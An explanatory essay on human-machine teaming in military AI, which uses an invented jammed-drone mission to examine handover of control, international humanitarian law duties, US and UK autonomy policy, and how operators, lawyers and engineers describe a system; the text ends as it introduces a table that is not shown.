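# Human-machine teaming in military AI: shared understanding, handover of control and lost communications

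## Who does what, and where control passes

Human-machine teaming, in military use, means dividing one task between people and machines that depend on each other's work. It covers two kinds of technology. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A decision-support system is software that helps a person decide by analysing information or recommending actions, such as which targets to attack. Autonomous weapons existed before the debate about them began. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the usual definition, which the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) share in substance, includes missile interceptors, radar-homing missiles and even landmines.

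Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024), in *What, Why and When?*, attribute the recent interest in teaming partly to the number of robots on the battlefield. Ukraine was reportedly losing more than 10,000 drones a month. Armed forces also hope that machines that steer themselves will keep working where communications fail and reduce operators' workload. Because the AI is still brittle, people have to stay close enough to catch its errors.

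When people and machines divide a task, they pass parts of it back and forth. A transition point is a moment in an operation when a task or decision passes between a person and a machine, or between two people who supervise the machine. The handover is the transfer of control at that point, from the first signal until the receiver is in effective control. Often a trigger starts the handover. A trigger is a condition set in advance that makes the system act, stop, request input or hand over control.

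### Team or tool

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the National Academies' review of the research for the US military, defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The members must be interdependent. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but does not form a team with them, because they have no role of their own in the task. Several soldiers who each report to an officer and receive separate orders are also not a team by this definition, because they do not depend on one another.

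*Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* (Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes teaming with a machine from simply using one by a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both sides. An artillery piece does what its crew expects, barring accidents, and produces no information that the crew must take into account. With an uncrewed aircraft that classifies targets, the operator's rules limit where it flies and what it may do, and its classifications change what the operator does next. This kind of feedback does not require a robot, and *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming* (Nurkin and Siegel, 2023) argues that the definition should include decision-support software, because most of people's interactions with military AI are with algorithms that have no physical form.

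Many researchers dislike the word "team". The National Academies committee reports that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman fears the word will mislead users about what they are getting, and that he prefers "supertools". *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) quotes another critic, Advait Sarkar, who observes that nobody speaks of carpenter-hammer collaboration. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) go further in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, arguing that collaborators need a roughly similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility, and that current AI has neither the capacities nor the status.

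Calling a machine a "teammate" could seriously confuse questions of responsibility. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recalls a fatal accident in 2018 in which a self-driving Uber car's driving system failed to identify a person with a bicycle and did not brake. Five years of argument over who was at fault ended when the human safety driver pleaded guilty, which a machine cannot do. A machine can keep a log that lets investigators reconstruct how it reached an output, but DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) warns against confusing this with accountability, which requires a human being to answer for the result.

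Defenders of the word accept nearly all of this. The National Academies committee rejects the idea that teammates must be equal in responsibility or authority, and notes that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) also uses the animal comparison to take a middle position. It says people who deploy an opaque system should see themselves as being like the handlers of a working dog, who know its habits, expect it to misbehave now and then, and answer for the decision to release it. Wood argues that machines execute processes and never act in the moral sense, so responsibility stays with the handler.

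The two camps disagree more about what the word "team" leads people to expect than about machines, and military usage gives the critics some support. Rickli and colleagues give the example of a drone operator whose aircraft uses image recognition to find targets for artillery. This fits the British Ministry of Defence's description of human-machine teaming, yet the operator and the software share no picture of the situation and never reallocate work between them. Rickli and colleagues therefore propose a continuum from tool to team. They put Project Maven, American software that flags objects in surveillance footage, near the tool end. Uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft that fly with a crewed jet are closer to the team end but do not reach it. The objections rule out a sense of "team" that includes common purpose and shared blame, but not the thinner sense of mutual dependence in one task.

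### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe a human's level of involvement as in, on or out of the loop. Human Rights Watch defined these three positions in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report against autonomous weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, acknowledges that the idea is appealing but calls it a simplified picture.

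Sentry guns, turrets that detect and track targets near a guarded position, show how simplified the labels "in the loop" and "out of the loop" are. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, places the sentry gun out of the loop, although a person can switch it on and off. It classifies the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome the same way, because a human's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, describe sentry guns that detect a target and then pass the decision to fire to a human command centre, which puts a person in the loop. They also count air-defence systems among the weapons that people supervise directly. Both accounts can be right, because the label depends on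 the mode in which the crew runs the weapon and on whether it is based on what the operator is allowed to do or has time to do.

Human Rights Watch called a weapon with a human on the loop "fully autonomous" if the supervision was limited enough. The loop labels also do not match official US vocabulary. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) noted that the American term "autonomous weapon system" covers both weapons with a human on the loop and those with a human out of the loop.

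Approval can be hollow too. Boulanin and colleagues distinguish four arrangements:

- users deliberate about every target before any use of force;
- the system lists targets and users choose among them;
- the system selects a target and users must approve the attack;
- the system selects and attacks, and users can only cancel.

The two middle arrangements appear to leave the decision to a human. Boulanin and colleagues argue that if the person merely rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, the weapon is autonomous and only appears to be remote-controlled. The same worry applies to decision-support software, which the loop labels don't cover because it doesn't fire weapons.

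A label for a whole system also hides differences between its functions. Lundgren and Wood break an attack into the steps that air forces use (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and note that a machine may be autonomous in some and not in others. Tracking a vehicle that a person has already identified raises fewer problems than finding one for a person to track. The division of work can change during a mission. In one of their examples, a missile-armed drone goes out only for reconnaissance, and its human overseers switch it to "reconnaissance and strike" after it finds enemy positions. The human role changes even though the aircraft is the same, so a useful description has to specify both the function and the time.

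### Three places to put control

Boulanin and colleagues ask instead what people can do to limit what a weapon does. The problem they address is that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so the person who activates it does not know exactly which target it will strike, or when, or where. They sort the remedies into three types.

People can limit the weapon itself. They can restrict it to one class of target, such as tanks, and confine it to a set area and length of time. They can also list places it must not strike, choose a munition with a small effect, and build in a fail-safe that stops the weapon or brings it back when it crosses a boundary or malfunctions. Designers create these options, and planners set the values before launch.

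They can also limit the environment of use by keeping civilians and friendly forces away, using measures such as exclusion zones at sea and in the air, or barriers and warning signs on land. But fences and signs failed to protect civilians from landmines, and states banned anti-personnel mines by treaty in 1997.

The remaining type is interaction between person and machine during use, in which the person may watch, approve, veto or take over. The person needs a communications link, enough understanding of the scene to judge it, and time. The delay between a command and its execution can range from milliseconds to minutes, and control becomes less direct as the delay grows.

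SIPRI and the ICRC tried the scheme on fictional scenarios at a workshop in 2019 and found no combination that suited every case. Boulanin and colleagues expect human interaction to always be necessary when the targets are people, because a person's legal protection can change in a moment, for instance if they surrender. For attacks on objects, limits on the weapon and the environment might be enough in some narrow circumstances. They add that decisions taken at earlier stages cannot replace judgement about a specific attack at the point of use, a condition that is hard to meet without a communications link.

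### Forty minutes over a search area

In a hypothetical mission, one operator at a ground station supervises one armed uncrewed aircraft as it spends 40 minutes searching a 10 km by 10 km area for air-defence vehicles. Until about minute 27, the aircraft steers itself and flags possible vehicles, but it may fire only if the operator approves the target. An adversary then jams the link for the rest of the flight. If the aircraft searches at an even pace, it covers 2.5 square kilometres a minute, so it searches about 33 of the 100 square kilometres while nobody can watch.

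| Transition point | Control before | Control after | What must cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning ends | Commander | Operator, within the commander's limits | Purpose, area, permitted targets, protected places, who may approve force, what to do if the link fails |
| Minute 0: search begins | Operator | Aircraft, for route and search | The same limits as settings, and confirmation that the aircraft has loaded them |
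| Minute 12: aircraft flags a vehicle | Aircraft | Operator, for the decision on force | Image, position, time of the image, the software's confidence, what is nearby, time left to decide |
| Minute 13: operator refuses | Operator | Aircraft, for route and search | The refusal, and whether to ignore that vehicle from now on |
| Minute 20: shift change | First operator | Second operator | Current mode, area covered, open and refused targets, faults, doubts about the link |
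| Minute 27: jamming begins | Operator | Aircraft, under its lost-link behaviour | Nothing can cross any more, so every instruction must already be on board |
| Minute 40: flight ends | Aircraft | Ground crew | State of the weapons, position, faults, stored recordings |
| Debrief | Operator and ground crew | Commander, engineers and lawyers | Logs, the reasons for each decision, what surprised the operator |

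For most of the flight, the operator is both on the loop for the search and in the loop for the use of force. At minute 27 the operator drops out of the loop for everything the aircraft is still free to do. Its lost-link behaviour, the setting for what it does when contact fails, determines what that includes. Nobody has delegated a decision to kill unless that setting permits firing, in which case somebody did so during planning, perhaps without thinking of it in those terms.

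All three types of control change in the same minute. Control through interaction is lost, leaving only the limits planners put into the weapon (the vehicle types, the edges of the square and the 40 minutes) and whatever they know about civilians in the area, which is by now at least 27 minutes old.

The shift change is easy to overlook because nothing about the machine changes. Suppose the vehicle at minute 12 was a civilian crane lorry, which the software misidentified as a missile launcher and the first operator recognised from its movements. At minute 23, the aircraft passes over the lorry and flags it again. If the second operator, who took over at minute 20, hasn't been told about the first operator's refusal and the reason for it, this known error will look like a new detection with a high confidence score. For this decision, the handover is complete only when the second operator also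 knows why the first refused.

Control also passes between people during planning. Boulanin and colleagues count everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack as a user, so the commander who drew the square shares control with the operator at the screen.

### Three professions, three questions

Operators, lawyers and engineers have to agree on what this aircraft can do, but each needs to know something different. The operator needs to know whether it can be used now, the lawyer whether the law allows its use against these targets and in this place, and the engineer whether it works as specified. They also become involved at different times. A UN expert group's sequence of phases, which Boulanin and colleagues reproduce, runs from early study through research and development, acquisition, deployment and use to assessment afterwards. Engineers do most of their work in the early phases.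 The final legal review and testing are part of acquisition, while operator training and mission planning come only with deployment.

In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) divide the roles differently, among developers, users and the integrators who must link the two. They consider the integrators important and often neglected. The same gap appears in the invented mission. The engineer may have tested the recognition software on the right vehicles, but with a working link. The lawyer may have approved the aircraft on the understanding that an operator would confirm every strike. At minute 27 the operator's screen is blank, so neither the test nor the approval covers the aircraft as it now flies.

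## What law and policy require of the human role

Whether the invented flight is still lawful after minute 27 depends on what the law requires people to do and when. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, has no treaty rule written for autonomous weapons. It places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and those duties stay the same whatever machine they use.

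### What attackers owe

The main written source of law is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Britain has ratified it, but the United States has not. The United States accepts the basic rules on attack as customary law, though it disputes some of the wording.

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and to spare fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under the duty of precaution, they must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target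 is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

Planners can do a good part of this work before launch, but not the same part for each duty.

| Duty | What planners can settle before launch | What may need information during the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Which vehicle types are targets, which places to avoid, how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher | Whether the object below is a launcher, and whether its crew is surrendering |
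| Proportionality | Size of the munition, likely number of civilians in each part of the square, a ceiling on acceptable harm | Whether civilians have arrived, and whether destroying this launcher still brings the expected advantage |
| Precautions | Choice of weapon, time of day, warnings, fresh reconnaissance | Verification of any vehicle that nobody had found before take-off |
| Cancelling or suspending | Boundaries, a time limit, conditions that make the aircraft hold fire | Any change that the planners did not foresee |

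The military advantage of a strike can change even when nothing on the ground moves, so the change is easy to overlook. Suppose the commander wants the air-defence vehicles destroyed so that crewed jets can cross the square at minute 35, but the jets turn back at minute 30. Destroying a launcher is now worth much less, and the civilian harm that the planners were willing to accept for it may have become excessive. The uncrewed aircraft still has the old estimate because it lost contact at minute 27.

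The human's legal duty depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol, it recorded its understanding that the word means practicable or practically possible, given all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Nobody can watch a target through a jammed link, so the law can hardly require the operator to do so at minute 30. But planners could feasibly have programmed the aircraft before launch to hold fire if the link failed, so the duty falls on them at that stage rather than on the operator during the jamming.

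The duty to cancel an attack raises a similar difficulty. Read literally, it arguably never arises for an operator whose screen is blank, because nothing "becomes apparent" to them. That reading would reward attackers for keeping themselves uninformed, and it fits badly with the separate duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

Lawyers also have to decide what counts as one attack. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary but does not specify where one attack ends and the next begins. If sending the aircraft into the square begins a single attack that lasts 40 minutes, the commander can weigh proportionality once, for the whole area. If each missile is a separate attack, somebody has to weigh proportionality for each one, which nobody can do after minute 27. Boulanin and colleagues' view that earlier decisions cannot replace judgement about a specific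 attack points towards this stricter reading.

### How much intervention is enough

In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland tries to derive the human role from these duties. He separates direct control of a weapon (assessing a target, aiming, pulling a trigger) from the much wider controls that states use to keep force within the law, including weapons reviews, training, rules of engagement and target vetting. Autonomy mainly displaces people from direct control, and McFarland uses the term "human intervention" only for direct control.

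International humanitarian law does not prescribe any type or amount of human intervention. McFarland still infers a minimum from the fact that legal obligations rest on people. The people responsible must remain able to meet those obligations in practice, which requires enough information about the attack, the weapon's behaviour and its surroundings, and enough power to change what the weapon does when circumstances change.

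A strict requirement that people be able to intervene would rule out many ordinary weapons. McFarland argues that armed forces already tolerate some inability to intervene, since crews cannot steer every missile in flight and mines may lie unsupervised for long periods. He therefore treats the requirement as risk management. The person responsible for a manual weapon has to operate it properly, while the person responsible for an autonomous one has to watch for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation, and respond to them. Some of the risks are specific to autonomous systems. Complex control software is hard to predict and tends to fail on problems its developers did not build it for, and one failure can lead to many if nobody can intervene.

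The legal answer therefore depends on the place and the mission. Thirteen minutes without a link might carry little risk over empty desert, with fresh reconnaissance and a well-tested classifier, but would carry a lot over a farming district with crane lorries on the roads. McFarland's comparison with missiles is of limited help, because a homing missile is usually out of reach for only a short time, on its way to something a person has already identified, whereas the aircraft would be finding its own targets across 33 square kilometres. Mines are a closer match, but the ban on anti-personnel mines makes them a poor precedent.

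The word "enough" also leaves the people who want to use the weapon to judge the risk. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, share McFarland's view that no single level of control suits every weapon and every use, so they call their approach "differentiated". But they reverse the burden of proof. They would apply the more stringent levels by default, because nobody can be certain how autonomous weapons will behave, and accept lower levels only for exceptions that states have listed in an international agreement.

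They also give the human three jobs that any exception must preserve. The person must act as a fail-safe who helps to prevent unlawful attacks, be someone a court can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives. McFarland's risk test covers the first job well. It covers the third much less well, since a machine that never made a mistake would still not be a moral agent. Whether McFarland's account is sufficient therefore depends on whether one thinks the law aims only at outcomes or that a human decision has value in itself.

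The two approaches could lead to opposite conclusions about the invented mission. McFarland's would let a commander show that the risk over this square is low enough. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's, the aircraft could not attack newly found vehicles after minute 27, however empty the desert, unless states had already agreed to an exception for that kind of use.

### The American directive

National policy settles some of the questions the treaties leave open. The best-known example is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and prohibited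 no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

The directive separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The software may find, track, identify and rank possible targets, and may time the shot, as long as the operator still decides what to engage. A specific target group means something like a particular formation of tanks, not a general class of target or a particular model of tank.

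The classification of the invented aircraft depends on that last point. It is semi-autonomous while the operator approves each vehicle. If its settings let it fire on newly found vehicles once it is jammed, it has an autonomous mode, because an order to attack any launcher of a certain model inside the square would not count as selection by an operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced, but concedes that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

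The directive's central requirement is that designers build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "failure" and "operating state" but not this phrase. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government explained that the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon, and that judgement over the use of force does not require manual control. A commander may therefore exercise it by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. Most of the directive is about procedure, and it would be fairer to say that the phrase gets its content from those procedures than to call it empty, as critics do.

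Senior review is the most demanding requirement. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. The same group must approve it again before fielding, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. They check, among other things, that the design allows human judgement, that test plans or results reflect realistic conditions and enemy countermeasures, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also need this approval, as do modified versions of approved weapons if their algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures have changed substantially.

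Some weapons escape senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that an operator supervises while they defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attack, by engaging objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again against objects;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects.

None of these fits an aircraft that hunts for launchers without a communications link. The list resembles the exceptions Amoroso and Tamburrini have in mind, but a large difference is that one government wrote it alone. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

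The directive requires the interface to make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, give transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained in what the system can do and how to use it lawfully. They must also review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including possible actions by an adversary against it. On the invented flight, the screen ought to have shown the operator at minute 26 whether the aircraft would fire without approval at minute 28.

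Another rule requires the system to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from the operator before continuing. Under jamming it can only terminate, because it cannot reach the operator. But losing the link does not by itself put the aircraft outside the intended limits, so it does not trigger the rule. A launcher that the aircraft finds at minute 30, inside the square and of a listed type, may satisfy every written limit. The U.S. Department of Defense counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, and states that this does not mean never engaging.

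The directive covers only weapons, so target-recommendation software that runs in a headquarters, separate from any weapon, does not need approval under it, even if its output determines what a hundred crews attack that day. The people who act on its recommendations must still meet all their duties under the law of armed conflict, including verifying targets.

### Revision in Washington

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gives the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The update must account for rapidly changing AI capabilities, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's policy. That policy calls for removing unnecessary barriers to deployment,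 but also for testing and for systems that people can monitor and correct. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase about human judgement.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No public report of a revised directive had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest known version. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without announcing it. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have been through review.

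Congress has meanwhile tried to put the human role into statute. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft repeats the standard of appropriate human judgement and spells out what it involves. Under the draft, operators must be able to supervise the system's operation and intervene in or terminate it. Fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control, the people in charge must receive adequate monitoring data, and the system must record the data and logic it uses to select targets.

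The draft would also write the existing review process into law, create a repository of incidents, and forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The language largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the draft is not a general limit on autonomy.

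These provisions come closer to McFarland's test than the directive does, because monitoring data and means of intervention are roughly what McFarland means by information and the ability to affect the weapon. Jamming is also a more serious problem for them than for the directive, because a duty to provide monitoring data is hard to meet when the link is down. Unless the final wording covers this case, the Pentagon's lawyers will have to decide whether the duty applies to the weapon's design or to every minute of its use.

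Congress has not finished the bill. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the House passed its version in July, the Senate committee's version stalled over spending and the war with Iran, and staff began to reconcile the two in September. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government and might include the defence act. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (2026) quotes Thune as saying that negotiations were continuing, with government funding due to run out on 11 December. The negotiators had not yet released the compromise text that will determine whether the committee's language on autonomy survives.

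### Geneva and London

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with excessive or indiscriminate effects. A group of government experts has worked for years on elements of a possible agreement, and its drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the word most supporters of a treaty prefer. "Context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate" is in US policy. It rules out one fixed level of control for every weapon but leaves open who decides what a given context requires.

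Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots jointly asked states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The states agreed to a weaker mandate, which gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible.

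The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. The hypothetical aircraft would probably be restricted rather than banned because it looks for vehicles, even though the vehicles have crews.

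Britain, unlike America, ratified the protocol, but its policy is about as flexible as America's. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean real-time supervision or control through parameters that people set beforehand. If parameters are enough, no person has to select the individual target, and the British debate is about how far to allow this. A House of Lords committee report, *Proceed with Caution* (2023), urged the government to embed human control at every stage, above all in the selection and attack of targets, and to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined to adopt a definition. Its approach would keep an aircraft useful when its communications are jammed, but the peers worry that a person who only sets parameters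 may not know enough about the object the weapon strikes.

### Speed and caution

People who argue for speed often mean two different things, one of which is faster procurement. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said that war was changing faster than the process that supports it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* mentions the war in Ukraine alongside the speech. By one estimate, drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties there. An army that needs years to approve a drone will face an enemy that changes its drones much more often, and its soldiers will suffer for the delay. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo in which the command's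 planners noted that the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not legislate.

The other argument concerns speed in combat. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. According to the chapter, the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. If an enemy's weapons act in seconds and its jammers cut the link, a force that requires a human to approve each shot may not get to fire. NSPM-11 also claims that AI can reduce harm to civilians by making operations more precise. A good classifier might well do better than a frightened crew, but this has to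 be demonstrated for each weapon in the conditions in which it will be used.

The doctrine also warns that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing present practice, while the chapter describes a possible future.

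A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a hurried update would pose to American and allied personnel as well. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Such caution has a military purpose, because soldiers have to fight beside these weapons, and a weapon that attacks the wrong vehicle may attack theirs.

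Some evidence suggests that practice already lags behind policy. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

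Faster reviews need not weaken the human role. A two-month review that looks at the right evidence protects civilians better than a two-year review that doesn't. Testing is harder to give up, because when the link fails, a person can learn and change less during the flight, and the lawfulness of an attack depends more on what planners knew beforehand. Planners can know how often the software confuses a lorry with a launcher only if somebody has measured it under jamming and in similar terrain. The Senate committee's draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that such systems work as expected against an adapting enemy. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

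## How operators, lawyers and engineers agree on what a system can do

The planners of the hypothetical flight must settle most of its legal questions before take-off, using facts that others gathered. Those facts get distorted as they pass between engineers, lawyers and operators, often because the three professions use the same word to mean different things.

### Four words that mislead

Engineers who train recognition software use "accuracy" to mean the share of test images that the software labels correctly, while gunners use it to mean how close a munition lands to the aim point. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017), Ford, a US Army lawyer, uses the gunners' sense when noting that a cruise missile fired from 1,000 miles away may be more accurate than an artillery round fired from ten. A lawyer who reads "95% accurate" in a test report may conclude that 95 of every 100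 attacks would hit a lawful target, but that is a different quantity and can be far lower.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, uses "reliable" in two senses on the same page. As an ethical principle, reliability is broad and includes security and the ability to cope with unexpected inputs. In the narrower sense, a system is reliable if its behaviour meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria, even if its outputs are not entirely predictable. An engineer can therefore call a detector reliable even if it misses one launcher in twenty, provided the specification allows that. An operator who hears the word probably expects the aircraft to behave the same way from one day to the next, and a lawyer may expect it not to target crane lorries.

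An engineer uses "target" to mean a category in the training data, while an operator means a particular vehicle on today's list. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A burnt-out launcher might fail this test and still get a high score from the software. The word "engage" is also ambiguous. Ford points out that it could refer to the moment when someone activates a weapon, when the weapon selects a target or when it applies force, and follows most commentators in choosing the last. A test log that records an engagement whenever the camera locks on will alarm a lawyer who counts only missile launches.

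At minute 30, with the link jammed, the three could disagree about whether the aircraft is under control. The engineer would say yes if the flight computer is holding course and height. The operator would say no, because no command gets through. The lawyer's answer would depend on what limits the planners set in advance. Each answer is correct by the standards of that person's profession, so nobody has an obvious reason to question it.

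### The people in between

Müller and colleagues give the job of catching such misunderstandings to integrators, who fit a new system into an existing organisation. Their 2025 study concerns AI that advises political and military leaders on whether to go to war. The developers of such a system often know little about politics or military operations, while its users mostly trained in the humanities, social sciences or law. Integrators have to explain to the developers how leaders will use the output, and to the leaders what the output means.

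The study rates the three groups on ten "pillars" of responsible work, from deciding whether to provide the system at all to planning for emergencies. Developers show a general lack of awareness on five, including the politics of the setting and whether anyone could tell that an output was wrong. Users show it on three, all about understanding the outputs and using them properly. No pillar appears on both lists, so each group could in principle make up for the other's gaps. Integrators have an equally serious gap only in emergency planning. The ratings are based on the researchers' experience of working with mathematicians and AI specialists, not on an experiment. They suggest where to look for misunderstandings but don't show how common they are.

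Knowledge alone is not enough, because the groups differ in power. An integrator may be an outside consultant whose users are ministers or generals who can overrule or dismiss them. Müller and colleagues warn that integrators in this position may keep quiet about faults. They recommend mandatory training for integrators, minimum standards for the role, and structured discussions with users that continue after the system enters service. Some users will resist the detail, as Müller and colleagues illustrate with American planning software from 2003. Its users kept asking for one simple way to enter their intentions and avoided the richer but more complex method it offered.

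Advice on going to war is also almost impossible to check, since nobody can know what would have happened if the government had decided otherwise. The invented aircraft is an easier case because investigators can often establish afterwards whether a vehicle was a launcher. If the three professions agree on what to record, they can settle many of their arguments with data.

### Writing one description

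Operators, lawyers and engineers can start from several published formats. CETaS (2024), a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a "system card" for British national security, a template that records a system's legal position, supply chain and performance. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* presents the same approach as a way for suppliers and government customers to communicate about risk. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written with the US Department of Defense in mind, organises the evidence around explicit claims. For the aircraft, one claim might be that the software wrongly flags fewer than one civilian lorry in a hundred in dry daylight, with a link to the supporting test.

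Whatever format they use, operators, lawyers and engineers should begin by describing the intended use in a sentence or two that they all read the same way. For an armed search aircraft, they might write: "The aircraft searches a 10 km by 10 km area in daylight for two named types of launcher, recommends vehicles to an operator, and fires only at vehicles the operator has approved." The word "only" excludes any mode in which the aircraft fires without the operator's approval. If the commander wants such a mode, it needs a separate description.

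The team then defines the operating envelope, the conditions in which tests have shown acceptable performance. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this the operational design domain. Each condition should be specific enough for an operator to tell when it no longer holds, so "visibility of at least 3 km" is better than "good weather". To list that condition, engineers must have tested the system at 3 km. The ministry warns that nobody should expect AI to be reliable outside this envelope, or free of errors inside it. For autonomous vehicles and robots from the civilian market, the team must also identify the conditions that military use adds, such as an enemy trying to deceive the software, and test how far they reduce performance.

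The team then lists known failures. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's rules, every model built for real-world use must come with a record of its known errors and weaknesses. Engineers tend to present these as numbers in a results table, which won't help an operator who has a minute to look at a grainy picture. With an entry such as "mistakes lorries with folded cranes for launchers, especially from behind", the operator knows what to check and the lawyer can see which civilians are at risk.

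With these three parts in place, the team can write the triggers. The figures in the table below are invented, like the flight.

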